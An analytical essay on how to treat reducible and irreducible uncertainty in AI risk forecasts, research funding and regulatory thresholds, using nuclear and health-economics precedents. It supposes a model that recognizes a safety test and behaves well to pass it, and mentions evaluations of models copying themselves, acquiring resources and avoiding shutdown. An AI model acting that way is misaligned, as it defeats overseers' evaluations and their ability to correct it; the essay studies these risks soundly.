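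Tadepalli's other objection is harder to settle. The forecast assumes that AI that is superhuman at AI research will soon become superhuman at nearly everything else. People who expect slower progress often reply that such AI would still need time to collect data in other fields. Tadepalli argues that METR's report shouldn't change anyone's mind about this assumption, because the report covers only AI research. Researchers could study how quickly today's models improve in fields where data is scarce, but they can't observe how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would master other fields until one exists.

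Waiting can settle other questions at almost no cost. When the institute's spring survey opened on April 20, the longest software tasks that an AI could complete with 80 percent success took skilled people 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the figure had risen by 84 percent of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months, so a funder who had paid for a study of that question in April would have wasted the money.

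Waiting is a poor plan for the most important questions, because the answers may come too late to act on. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the world will find out only when the AI arrives in 2027. A government that wants safeguards in place beforehand should treat the arrival date as irreducibly uncertain and prepare for an early one, while funding studies that can finish in time.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

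Some critics object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophes at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a probability from a tested theory. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI and no tested theory of it, so forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on.

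*Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risk, argues that the risks involve "deep ambiguity" because analysts haven't thought of many of the possible catastrophes and so can't assign probabilities to them. The cyber model has this weakness, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. *Dark Speculation* still favors numerical estimates. It proposes that people write detailed scenarios of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

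Forecasters can reply that people who decline to give a probability still make a judgment about the risk. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe is acting as if the spending would lower the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. If it states that number, others can challenge it. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

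Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, so readers can't correct for the errors by moving every date earlier or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers 38 questions that now have answers. Participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026)計 estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The group's August model then gave too low a probability to the speed-up that METR reported.

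Better forecasters may help reduce this uncertainty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He says researchers still need to learn how much worse these systems do on less traditional questions, including conditional ones such as "If the Democrats win, how likely is a stock market crash?" The 2027 forecast, which includes a condition about a slowdown, is also of this kind.

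Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for small probabilities, where even a good record proves little. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance and another gives each 0.1 percent. If none of them happens, the evidence favors the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten, and there will never be 100 AI catastrophes to score. A forecaster's record of predicting AI test scores is reasonable evidence about how soon dangerous abilities will arrive, but it helps very little in deciding whether a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe should be 0.1 or 10 percent.

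## Deciding which research to fund

A funder who reads that a 1 percent risk estimate could as easily be 0.1 or 10 percent may want to pay for research to find out which is right. The value of that research depends on what people would do differently if they knew the answer.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information puts a number on this. For perfect information, which removes all doubt, it is the expected value of the best choice after learning the truth, minus the expected value of the best choice now:

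value of perfect information = E[max over *a* of *v(a, z)*] − max over *a* of E[*v(a, z)*]

Here *a* is an action, *z* is the truth, and *v(a, z)* is how well the action turns out. In the first term, the decision maker learns *z* and then picks the best action. In the second, the decision maker picks before learning *z*.

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a new model. In millions of dollars, releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −90, and holding the model back is worth 0. The developer thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the model is dangerous, so releasing it is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2 on average. That is more than 0, so the developer should release it. A developer who could learn the truth first would release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.92 × 10 = 9.2 on average. Perfect information is worth the difference,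 7.2, and no study of the model can be worth more than that.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose one raises an alarm for 80 percent of dangerous models, but also for 10 percent of safe ones. The chance that the model is safe and passes is 82.8 percent, and the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 1.6 percent. After an alarm, the chance of danger is 41 percent, so the developer holds the model back and gets 0. Releasing only after a pass is therefore worth 0.828 × 10 − 0.016 × 90 = 6.84. Releasing without the study is worth 2, so the study is worth 6.84 − 2 = 4.84. It is worth buying at a price of 3 but not at 6, although the developer would learn the same thing at either price.

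If the 8 percent is a matter of luck in every release, the study has no value because there is nothing for it to detect.

Research to develop safeguards may still be worth funding. If a filter cuts the chance of disaster from 8 to 4 percent, the value of releasing the model rises from 2 to 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 6, so the filter is worth 4. A funder who takes "irreducible" to mean "no research needed" would reject this work as well as studies of the model.

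### Reducible uncertainty that isn't worth reducing

Lohn's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, attributes uncertainty about AI risk more to ignorance than to randomness. Kutej and Rass recommend reducing uncertainty from missing knowledge by collecting data and improving models. Together, these claims suggest that funders should pay for a great deal of research on AI risk. That may be the right decision, but the fact that the uncertainty is reducible is not enough to justify it.

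An answer that doesn't change the decision is worth nothing to the person deciding. With the payoffs above, the developer should release the model if the chance of danger is below 10 percent and hold it back if the chance is higher. The table shows what the same study is worth for different starting beliefs.

| Chance of danger before the study | After a pass | After an alarm | Value of perfect information | Value of the study |
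|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8% | 1.9% | 41% | 7.2 | 4.84 |
| 20% | 5.3% | 67% | 8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 18% | 89% | 5 | 0 |

A developer whose initial estimate is 1 percent would release the model even after an alarm, and one who starts at 50 percent would hold it back even after a pass. The study changes both estimates a lot, but it is useless to both developers because neither estimate crosses 10 percent.

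A study's value also depends on who is deciding. Suppose a dangerous release would cost the public 900, and the developer would bear only 90 of that. A regulator who counts the full cost should hold the model back if the chance of danger is above about 1.1 percent. A pass lowers the chance only from 8 to 1.9 percent, so the regulator would hold the model back either way, and the study that is worth 4.84 to the developer is worth nothing to the regulator. A study that caught 95 percent of dangerous models, with the same false alarms, would be worth 4.68 to the regulator. Governments therefore have a good reason to pay for some studies, since a developer may stop improving its tests long before they are good enough for anyone else.

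Some studies take too long to be worth waiting for. Suppose the model will be useful for ten months before a better one replaces it, and earns its 10 evenly over that time. If the study takes three months, releasing a safe model afterwards is worth only 7, and the value of the study falls from 4.84 to 2.36. If it takes six months, waiting for the result is worth 1.87, which is less than the 2 from releasing the model at once. The developer could instead release the model now and study it while people use it. This works only if the harm would come slowly and the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior).

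### Learning that widens the range or misleads

Research can also leave people less certain than before, as earlier examples showed, and this can be the most useful thing a study does. When the study raises an alarm, the developer's confidence that the model is safe falls from 92 percent to 59 percent. Only this result changes what the developer does, since a pass just makes the developer more certain. A funder who pays for narrower ranges would therefore reward the result that doesn't affect the developer's decision.

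In a 2013 paper, Alexis Hannart and colleagues used the term "disconcerting learning" for cases where better knowledge leads to more uncertainty, and argued that research on climate sensitivity was prone to it. The arithmetic of feedbacks shows how this can happen. Without feedbacks such as extra water vapor, doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks supply a fraction *f* of the final warming, the total is 1.2 / (1 − *f*). Suppose scientists think *f* is between 0.4 and 0.6, which means 2 to 3°C of warming. If better data then show that *f* is between 0.6 and 0.75, its range narrows, but the range for warming becomes 3 to 4.8°C, almost twice as wide as before.

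When an AI task takes many steps, narrowing the uncertainty about each step can widen the uncertainty about the whole task. If an agent gets each step right 80 to 90 percent of the time, it completes 20 steps in a row 1 to 12 percent of the time. If testers then find that the true figure per step is 90 to 96 percent, the range for all 20 steps becomes 12 to 44 percent.

It's worse when research makes people confident of something false. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called this "negative learning" in 2008, and one of their examples was the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, scientists improved their models of the chemistry of the upper atmosphere and lowered their estimates of how much ozone industrial gases would destroy. But the models left out reactions on cloud particles over Antarctica, where British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

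Even a free study can leave a developer worse off if the developer misjudges how reliable it is. The formula for the value of information never gives a negative number because it assumes that people know how reliable a study is and can ignore it if it doesn't help. Suppose the model in the release example recognizes the test and behaves well, so the study catches only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same as its rate of false alarms, but the developer still believes it catches 80 percent. After a pass, the developer thinks the chance of danger is 1.9 percent, when it is still 8. Relying on the study is then worth 1.8, compared with 2 for ignoring it. The loss would be much larger if the developer also removed a safeguard because the model had passed.

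### How far near-term questions would move the estimates

It is much less obvious which answers would matter for the largest AI risks than in the release example, where everybody knows what the study can find. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure which ones would.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely to happen before then and would change that probability a lot. These events formed a "conditional tree" for each person, in which every branch is an event that may or may not happen. The institute offered $1,000 for the best questions and turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score.

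Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and a shorter list went into a longer survey, which 11 experts also answered in part. For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of extinction would be if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues then calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average:

share removed = (entropy now − expected entropy after the answer) / entropy now

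The numerator of this fraction is mutual information, which many machine-learning researchers use to measure epistemic uncertainty. A question whose answer would show for certain whether AI will cause extinction would score 100 percent.

The best question about events before 2030 was whether AI systems will stop a substantial number of people from, for example, using their money, voting or moving freely. It scored 3.55 percent with the superforecasters and 1.26 percent with the experts. The experts found later questions much more informative. Their average score was 0.63 percent for questions about 2030 and 5.9 percent for questions about 2050 to 2070, with almost 15 percent for whether anyone will have built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. The answers these experts would learn the most from are therefore decades away, which is a problem for a government that has to act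 this decade.

These small scores are easy to underrate, because a question can score low even when one of its answers would greatly change a person's estimate. For example, a person might put the risk at 25 percent and give some event a 20 percent chance of happening. If they would lower their estimate to about 6 percent if the event happened and raise it to 30 percent if it didn't, the question would score only about 5 percent.

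The ranking of the questions is shaky. The superforecasters' 3.55 percent depends mostly on one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings. The forecasters' views were not very stable either. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk, which helped raise the group's average from 0.25 to 0.94 percent. Events or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios might explain this change.

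Superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from public forecasting websites. For events before 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The superforecasters found a question about how well a language model will play chess essentially uninformative about extinction. So it is probably worth thinking hard about which question to ask before funding research to answer it, even if nobody can say which of the good questions is best.

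### Questions that people disagree about

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested how likely research is to settle the argument between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't. They brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to read, argue and make forecasts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

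The concerned and skeptical groups barely converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

The groups also forecast the answers to 33 questions that would be resolved by 2030 and that they thought might explain their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization will conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each group, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5 percent of the 23-percentage-point gap, or roughly 1 point.

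Most of that would come from the case where nobody finds these dangerous abilities in AI models. In this pair, the concerned person would go from 23 to 19 percent if nobody found them, and to 31 percent if somebody did. The skeptic would stay at about 0.2 percent either way, so a discovery would push the two further apart.

Learning the answers to some questions would, on average, widen the gap between two people's estimates of the risk. One question was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers will say by 2030 that they have halved their own estimates. A concerned participant who started at 30 percent would go down to 15 if they did and up to about 34 if they didn't. The skeptic in the pair, who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't move in either case. The concerned participant thought there was a 20 percent chance that the researchers would say this, and the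 skeptic thought 1 percent. If we assume a compromise probability of about 5 percent, the expected gap grows from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

No single study could be expected to do much better. If a skeptic who gives a risk of 0.1 percent thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of soon believing in a risk above 1 percent, the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their current estimate. Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) point out in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* that if answering one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

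Near-term answers may not even show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. A funder who pays for short-term forecasts to learn which camp is right about 2100 could easily get no answer.

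### From information to decisions

The institute calls its measure "value of information", but it includes no decision or payoffs. It measures how much someone would learn from an answer, which can be a poor guide to how much the answer is worth.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of how informative a participant's own best question typically was. A concerned person at 25 percent would move to about 6 percent after one answer or 30 percent after the other, for a score of about 5 percent. A skeptic at 1 percent would move to about 3.4 or 0.4 percent, for a score of about 9.5 percent. In both cases, the first answer has a 20 percent chance. Suppose two developers hold these beliefs about the model in the release example. The concerned developer would hold the model back now but release it after the first answer, so the question is worth about 0.76 to the first developer. The skeptical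 developer would release it whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing to the second, although its score is almost twice as high.

One of the skeptics in the study similarly thought that governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity, because both are far too high. Anyone who agrees should spend a lot on reducing the risk and very little on finding out which estimate is right.

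Many of the institute's questions also can't be answered by research today, such as whether two superpowers will be at war in 2030. A funder could, however, pay for METR's evaluation or for work on whether a proposed alignment method is sound. A list of informative questions is a good place to start, but the funder then has to ask which of them a study could answer, by when, and who would act on the result.

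In health technology assessment, economists advise health services on whether to pay for a treatment, and they routinely estimate what further research would be worth. Suppose switching to a new drug has a 70 percent chance of gaining $1,000 per patient, counting health benefits in money and subtracting costs, and a 30 percent chance of losing $1,000. On average, switching gains $400, so the health service should switch if it has to decide now. Perfect information would avoid the loss in the 30 percent of cases where switching is a mistake, so it is worth $300 per patient. If 20,000 patients will need the drug before something better replaces it, perfect information is worth $6 million, and a $2 million trial may be worth running. For a rare disease with 500 patients, the same trial isn't worth running, because even perfect information would be worth only $150,000.

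Health economists also separate the two kinds of uncertainty when they value research. Some patients will do badly on even the best drug, and a trial can't change that. Analysts therefore average over this variation between patients, and calculate the value of information only from uncertainty about the averages, such as how well the drug works on average. In 2006, Karl Claxton and Mark Sculpher described British pilot studies that had used such calculations to help set priorities for publicly funded health research.

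AI funders can't copy this method exactly. A health service knows roughly how many patients it has and what it will pay for a year of healthy life. Nobody has agreed on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, or on how much it matters if a useful model is delayed by a month. The method should work best for narrow decisions, such as whether to run a trial with novices before releasing a model. For extinction risk, the answer would depend almost entirely on the payoffs the analyst made up.

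### The incentive to say "reducible"

If funders pay to reduce epistemic uncertainty, researchers have a reason to call their uncertainty epistemic. They can do so sincerely, because people who have spent ten years on a question usually believe they can answer it, and almost any uncertainty counts as epistemic if it only has to be reducible in principle. Climate scientists in 1990 sincerely hoped that research would narrow the range for climate sensitivity, but that took decades.

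Competition makes this worse. Suppose ten teams propose studies worth about the same, and each makes an honest but rough guess at the value of its own. A funder who picks the highest guess will usually fund the team that overestimated the most.

Developers can have the opposite incentive. A company that wants to release a model next week would prefer to call the remaining uncertainty irreducible, because then there is no reason to wait for another test. Since the two groups would be biased in opposite directions, a funder or regulator needs to know who applied the label to correct for the bias.

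This is a serious objection to a bare label but a weaker one to labeling in general, because researchers already end their papers by asking for more research and would keep doing so without the word "epistemic." A more detailed label would make the claim easier to check. Funders could ask applicants to name the decision that the study might change, the date of the result, and how the estimate would change after each possible finding. An applicant who writes "a 16 percent chance of an alarm, which would raise the chance of danger from 8 to 41 percent" has made a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

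A funder with many grants could compare applicants' predictions with what their studies achieve. Suppose 40 applicants each say that their study has an even chance of changing a decision, and only 8 of the studies do. If the applicants had been right and the studies were independent, 8 or fewer would succeed about one time in 10,000, so the funder should discount the next round of estimates. It would also help to ask someone who won't get the money to estimate a study's value. The institute's own studies suggest that researchers can be candid about this. Although the institute depends on forecasting for its income, it reported that learning the answers to even its best questions about 2030 would remove only a few percent of the uncertainty.

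## How thresholds should treat each kind

A threshold is usually a single number, while a risk estimate may be a second-order distribution. Whoever applies the threshold must choose which point of the distribution to compare with it, and some choices penalize uncertainty from missing knowledge more than uncertainty from chance.

### Three rules for one limit

Under a mean rule, a system passes if the average of its possible risks is below the limit. Under a 95th-percentile rule, it passes if the evaluators are at least 95 percent sure that the true risk is below the limit. Under a combined rule, it has to pass both tests.

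Suppose the limit is a 2 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. System A has a known risk of 1 in 10,000. There is a 90 percent chance that System B's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 9.1 in 10,000. B's mean risk is also 1 in 10,000, so both systems pass the mean rule. But B fails the 95th-percentile rule because the evaluators are only 90 percent sure that its risk is below the limit.

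The percentile rule is not always stricter. System C, for example, has a 96 percent chance of a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 4 percent chance of a risk of 1 in 100.

| System | Possible risks per 10,000 | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean rule | Percentile rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 0.1 (90%) or 9.1 (10%) | 1 | 9.1 | Pass | Fail |
| C | 0.1 (96%) or 100 (4%) | 4.1 | 0.1 | Fail | Pass |

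C's mean risk is twice the limit, yet it passes the percentile rule, which ignores any possibility less than 5 percent likely. A percentile rule alone is therefore a poor choice for catastrophes. The combined rule stops both B and C.

The case for a regulator stopping B while allowing A is less clear. A and B are equally likely to cause a catastrophe over one year. A filter that halves the risk prevents as much expected harm on A as on B, so a regulator who spends more on B gets less for the money.

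One reason to be stricter with B is that all its copies share the same unknown. Running 10,000 copies of either system for a year would cause one catastrophe on average. But the chance of five or more is 0.4 percent with A and 9.5 percent with B, even though B is less likely to cause any at all (19 percent, compared with 63 percent for A). A society that could recover from one catastrophe but not from five should prefer A, unless it could withdraw every copy of B after the first catastrophe.

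The other reason is that research can help with B. A perfect test would have a 90 percent chance of showing that B is ten times safer than A, while no test can improve the estimate for A. So B may deserve a delay that A doesn't, even though B is no more dangerous on average.

The percentile rule also gives developers a reason to argue about labels. Suppose B is dangerous because of random events in training, which go wrong in 10 percent of runs. The developer could label that as chance and describe B as "a system from a process with a known risk of 1 in 10,000". B would then pass the percentile rule, although nothing about it has changed. Unwin's team found the same effect when they relabeled the welding stress in their reactor pipe. The mean is 1 in 10,000 under either description, so the mean rule gives developers no reason to relabel.

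Both rules can give the wrong result if the 10 percent estimate is wrong. B would pass the percentile rule if the developer could argue the figure down to just under 5 percent, and it would fail the mean rule if the true figure were above 21 percent.

### The law on a nuclear waste repository

US law already treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a radioactive waste repository in New Mexico. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* (2006) limit the total amount of radioactive material that escapes over 10,000 years. The chance of releasing more than certain quantities must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than ten times those quantities must be less than 1 in 1,000. These limits are about chance, because they allow for some bad luck over that period.

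*Results of performance assessments* (2006), a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, deals with missing knowledge. Analysts must give every uncertain input a probability distribution and draw random values from its whole range. Each set of values produces one risk curve, as in the nested simulations for earthquakes. The application to run the repository must show the full range of curves and demonstrate "at least a 95 percent level of statistical confidence" that their mean meets the limits.

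That rule applies to the mean of the curves, not to their 95th percentile. The 95 percent confidence level only allows for the error from simulating a limited number of curves. Suppose 90 percent of the curves for a site give a 1 percent chance of exceeding the permitted quantities, and the other 10 percent give a 60 percent chance. The mean is 6.9 percent, which is under the limit of 10. With 50 curves, the upper confidence limit on this mean is about 11 percent, so the site fails. With 300 curves, it is about 8.6 percent, so the site passes. The extra curves add no knowledge about the site, and one curve in ten is still far above the limit.

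To keep analysts from missing the worst curves, the law requires them to run enough that the highest has at least a 95 percent chance of being above the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce. The chance that *n* random curves all fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^*n*, which drops to 5 percent at about 298 curves. The Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2009) therefore uses 300 curves, each based on 10,000 simulated futures. All 300 were below the limits, so WIPP would have passed a percentile rule as well.

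*Results of compliance assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires 95 percent confidence that both the mean and the median meet the standards for radiation doses and groundwater contamination. This is a legal example of a combined rule, but the median adds little protection against rare dangers. In most risk estimates, as in the earthquake example, a few very high values pull the mean above the median, so a site that passes on the mean will usually pass on the median too.

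### Nuclear regulators near a limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also relies mainly on the mean. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain how power companies and NRC staff should handle uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) when a company asks to change something at a reactor. They note that in typical reactor studies the mean falls around the 70th to 80th percentile, so it is already more cautious than the median.

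NRC staff sort applications by how close the mean risk estimate is to the limit. If the mean is about a tenth of the limit or less, a company can usually explain in words why the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. The staff ask for more justification as the mean approaches the limit, and they ask for the most when it exceeds the limit. A high 95th percentile alone doesn't move an application into a stricter category, but the staff may look closely at the whole distribution if the mean is near or above the limit.

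This is a sensible use of effort, because uncertainty matters most near the limit. But the staff could miss the danger in systems like B, whose mean appears to be well below the limit. The guidance partly addresses this by treating doubts about the model separately. A company must rerun its analysis with other reasonable assumptions and report any that would raise the result to the limit. If the dangerous version of B came from a rival model of how the system works, rerunning the analysis would reveal it.

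Even under a mean rule, evaluators need to know what is uncertain. Suppose a reactor has two identical pumps that share the same unknown failure rate, which is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent. The chance that both fail is the average of 0.01 percent and 0.81 percent, or 0.41 percent. An analyst who treated the pumps as unrelated would square the mean rate of 5 percent and get only 0.25 percent. Drouin and colleagues warn that ignoring this correlation makes the mean too low. An AI developer who uses two copies of the same model to monitor an agent could make the same mistake.

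The NRC can also accept compensatory measures and monitoring. For example, a power company might post a guard to watch for fires while a fire barrier is missing. A guard helps against fires that grow slowly but is useless against a sudden electrical explosion, so the company has to know which kind it faces. When nobody can predict how a change will affect a plant's equipment, the company can assume that the equipment's failure rate will rise by some factor, show that the added risk would still be small, and then monitor the plant to check that the rate stays within that factor. This lets the company act before the question is answered, provided that the equipment gives some warning before anything serious happens.

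### Safety margins in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers define levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin that accounts for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties". The chapter's examples include a model that improves after the assessment, testers who fail to bring out its full abilities, and users who get around the safeguards.

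The code doesn't specify how big the margin should be or require developers to estimate how much of it further testing could remove. That amount differs a lot between the examples. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model's success rate at breaking into a network is above 25 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower, the developer can accept at most 7 successes in 50 attempts, or 14 percent. With 800 attempts, it can accept about 22 percent. The extra attempts cut the margin from 11 percentage points to less than 3. But they don't reduce the uncertainty about whether users will get around the safeguards next year, so the developer should keep the part of the margin that allows for that.

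The code also lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is a practical basis for choosing the size of the margin. For example, OpenAI's predictions of misbehavior were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. A developer with this record and a limit of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might require a predicted rate below 2. Even that margin would have been too small for "calculator hacking", where the prediction was off by a factor of 21.

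A threshold needs no separate margin for chance. If a developer knew that a model's rate of harm was exactly one in 10,000 uses, that rate would already account for chance, and the developer would only have to decide whether it was acceptable. If it wasn't, the developer would have to lower it with better safeguards.

### Expected harm with missing inputs

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' thresholds and proposes common minimums. Most of the wording it collects doesn't specify how to treat uncertainty. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which suggests using the mean. OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anthropic removed its cyber category in February 2026, after an earlier version had left the exact threshold undecided.

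For biological weapons, developers have sometimes acted as if they used a high percentile. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level without definitive evidence that it had, and Anthropic provisionally did much the same for Claude Opus 4. These decisions were cautious, but without a stated percentile, nobody can tell how much doubt is enough to prompt such a decision.

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues base their thresholds on expected harm. They calculate it much as Murray's team did for cyberattacks, subtract the damage that would happen without AI, and adjust the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and can be more than 1 for published weights.

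Their example is a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They estimate that public access to it would add about $68 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks, compared with a reference level of $1 billion. To stay below that level, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows.

These are single values, most of which Anterola and colleagues chose for illustration. They have not yet calculated a full distribution. The estimate is proportional to present damage from cybercrime, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying this input alone across that interval gives added damage from public access of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Even the lowest figure is far above $1 billion, so a better estimate of present damage wouldn't change the conclusion about public access.

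It might change the conclusion about vetted access. Suppose vetting users cuts exposure to 1 percent. The added damage is then $680 million at the central estimate, which is under the reference level, but $1.36 billion at the top of the interval. Like system B, the model passes if a regulator applies the threshold to the central estimate and fails if the regulator applies it to a high percentile, so in this case the regulator has a reason to pay for better estimates.

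Anterola and colleagues also say where better numbers could come from:

| Missing input | What could supply it |
|---|---|
| Present damage from each type of attack | Surveys of victims, records of breaches, insurance claims |
| How much AI adds | Tests on practice networks, expert elicitation, records of AI-assisted crime |
| How well each kind of release limits access | Audits of identity checks, monitoring and protection against theft |
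| How much AI helps with the hardest steps of a biological attack | A standard expert elicitation shared by all developers |

This table is close to a list of reducible uncertainties. It would be more useful to a regulator if it included dates and estimated how much each answer could change the total. The uncertainty in the last row is less reducible than the others. Experts can give more careful probabilities, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened.

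The two proposed minimum thresholds for misuse treat uncertainty in opposite ways. For cyberattacks, a model crosses the minimum threshold if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network often enough that the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above zero. This rule is meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because the lower limit of the interval used is above zero after any success. One success in 10 attempts gives an interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent, so the model crosses the threshold.

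No successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence of safety, so it would be better to require more attempts and add a rule for the upper limit.

A model would cross the proposed threshold for biological weapons if, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, it increased an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. This rule could give very different results from one based on the central estimate. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 improved scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's signal level of 2, and the published results had no confidence intervals. Under a 90th-percentile test, that score would have stayed below 2 only if its standard error were about 1 percent or less, which no small trial could achieve.

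Being stricter about biological weapons than about cyberattacks is defensible, because developers can repeat a cyber test cheaply and the worst biological attacks could do more lasting damage. But the data for this threshold don't exist yet, and Anterola and colleagues present it as a target for future work.

### Upper and lower bounds

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that this definition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. When data are scarce, a cautious evaluator could use the upper confidence bound for the probability of harm, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary rules could use the lower bound. Since the Act leaves many of these assessments to the companies themselves, they could choose whichever method gives the lowest risk estimate,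 a practice Gasiola, Cen and Zufall call "risk hacking".

Collecting less data can make a system look safer. Suppose a careless developer tests a system 20 times and sees no harm, while a careful one tests the same system 3,000 times and sees one case. If each reports the share of tests that caused harm, the careless developer reports zero and the careful one reports 0.03 percent, so the developer who did less work seems to have the safer system. The 95 percent upper bounds on the rate of harm are about 14 percent for the careless developer and 0.16 percent for the careful one, which puts them in the right order.

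An upper bound gives developers a reason to test, which may be the best argument for using one when the uncertainty is reducible. But Gasiola and colleagues note that measurement is especially expensive for small companies. A regulator could reduce that cost by letting companies share tests of the same underlying model.

A threshold also has to specify whether the probability applies to a single conversation or a year of them, since small risks can add up.

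Gasiola and colleagues also object to using expected harm alone, since it can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minor. On their reading of the Act, a regulator would first ask how bad the harm could be and estimate probabilities only for the severe cases. This is a reasonable way to decide what to study but a weaker rule for what to allow, because almost any powerful technology could do terrible harm in some imaginable case. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, which would at least show regulators when the conclusion depends on the method.

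### A hold or a safeguard

The label is more useful for choosing what to do about a risk than for deciding whether the risk is too high. For system B, the natural response is a temporary hold while a specific study is done. The regulator could give an outside team three months to look for the fault that separates the dangerous kind from the safe kind, and agree in advance to release B if the team finds nothing.

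The percentile rule also determines how good the study has to be. If the study never raises false alarms, it must catch at least 53 percent of dangerous systems for a pass to bring the chance that B is the dangerous kind below 5 percent. If it catches 90 percent, a pass lowers that chance to 1.1 percent and B's mean risk to about 1 in 50,000. A study that catches only 40 percent isn't a good reason for a hold, because B would fail the percentile rule even if it passed the study.

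A hold makes no sense for system A, because its risk will be the same in three months. If a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, the developer can release the system now. If it isn't, the developer needs a safeguard, such as a filter, a limit on what the system can do, or a person who approves its riskiest actions. The safeguard has to stay for as long as the system runs, because no finding will make it unnecessary. The developer should keep checking that it works.

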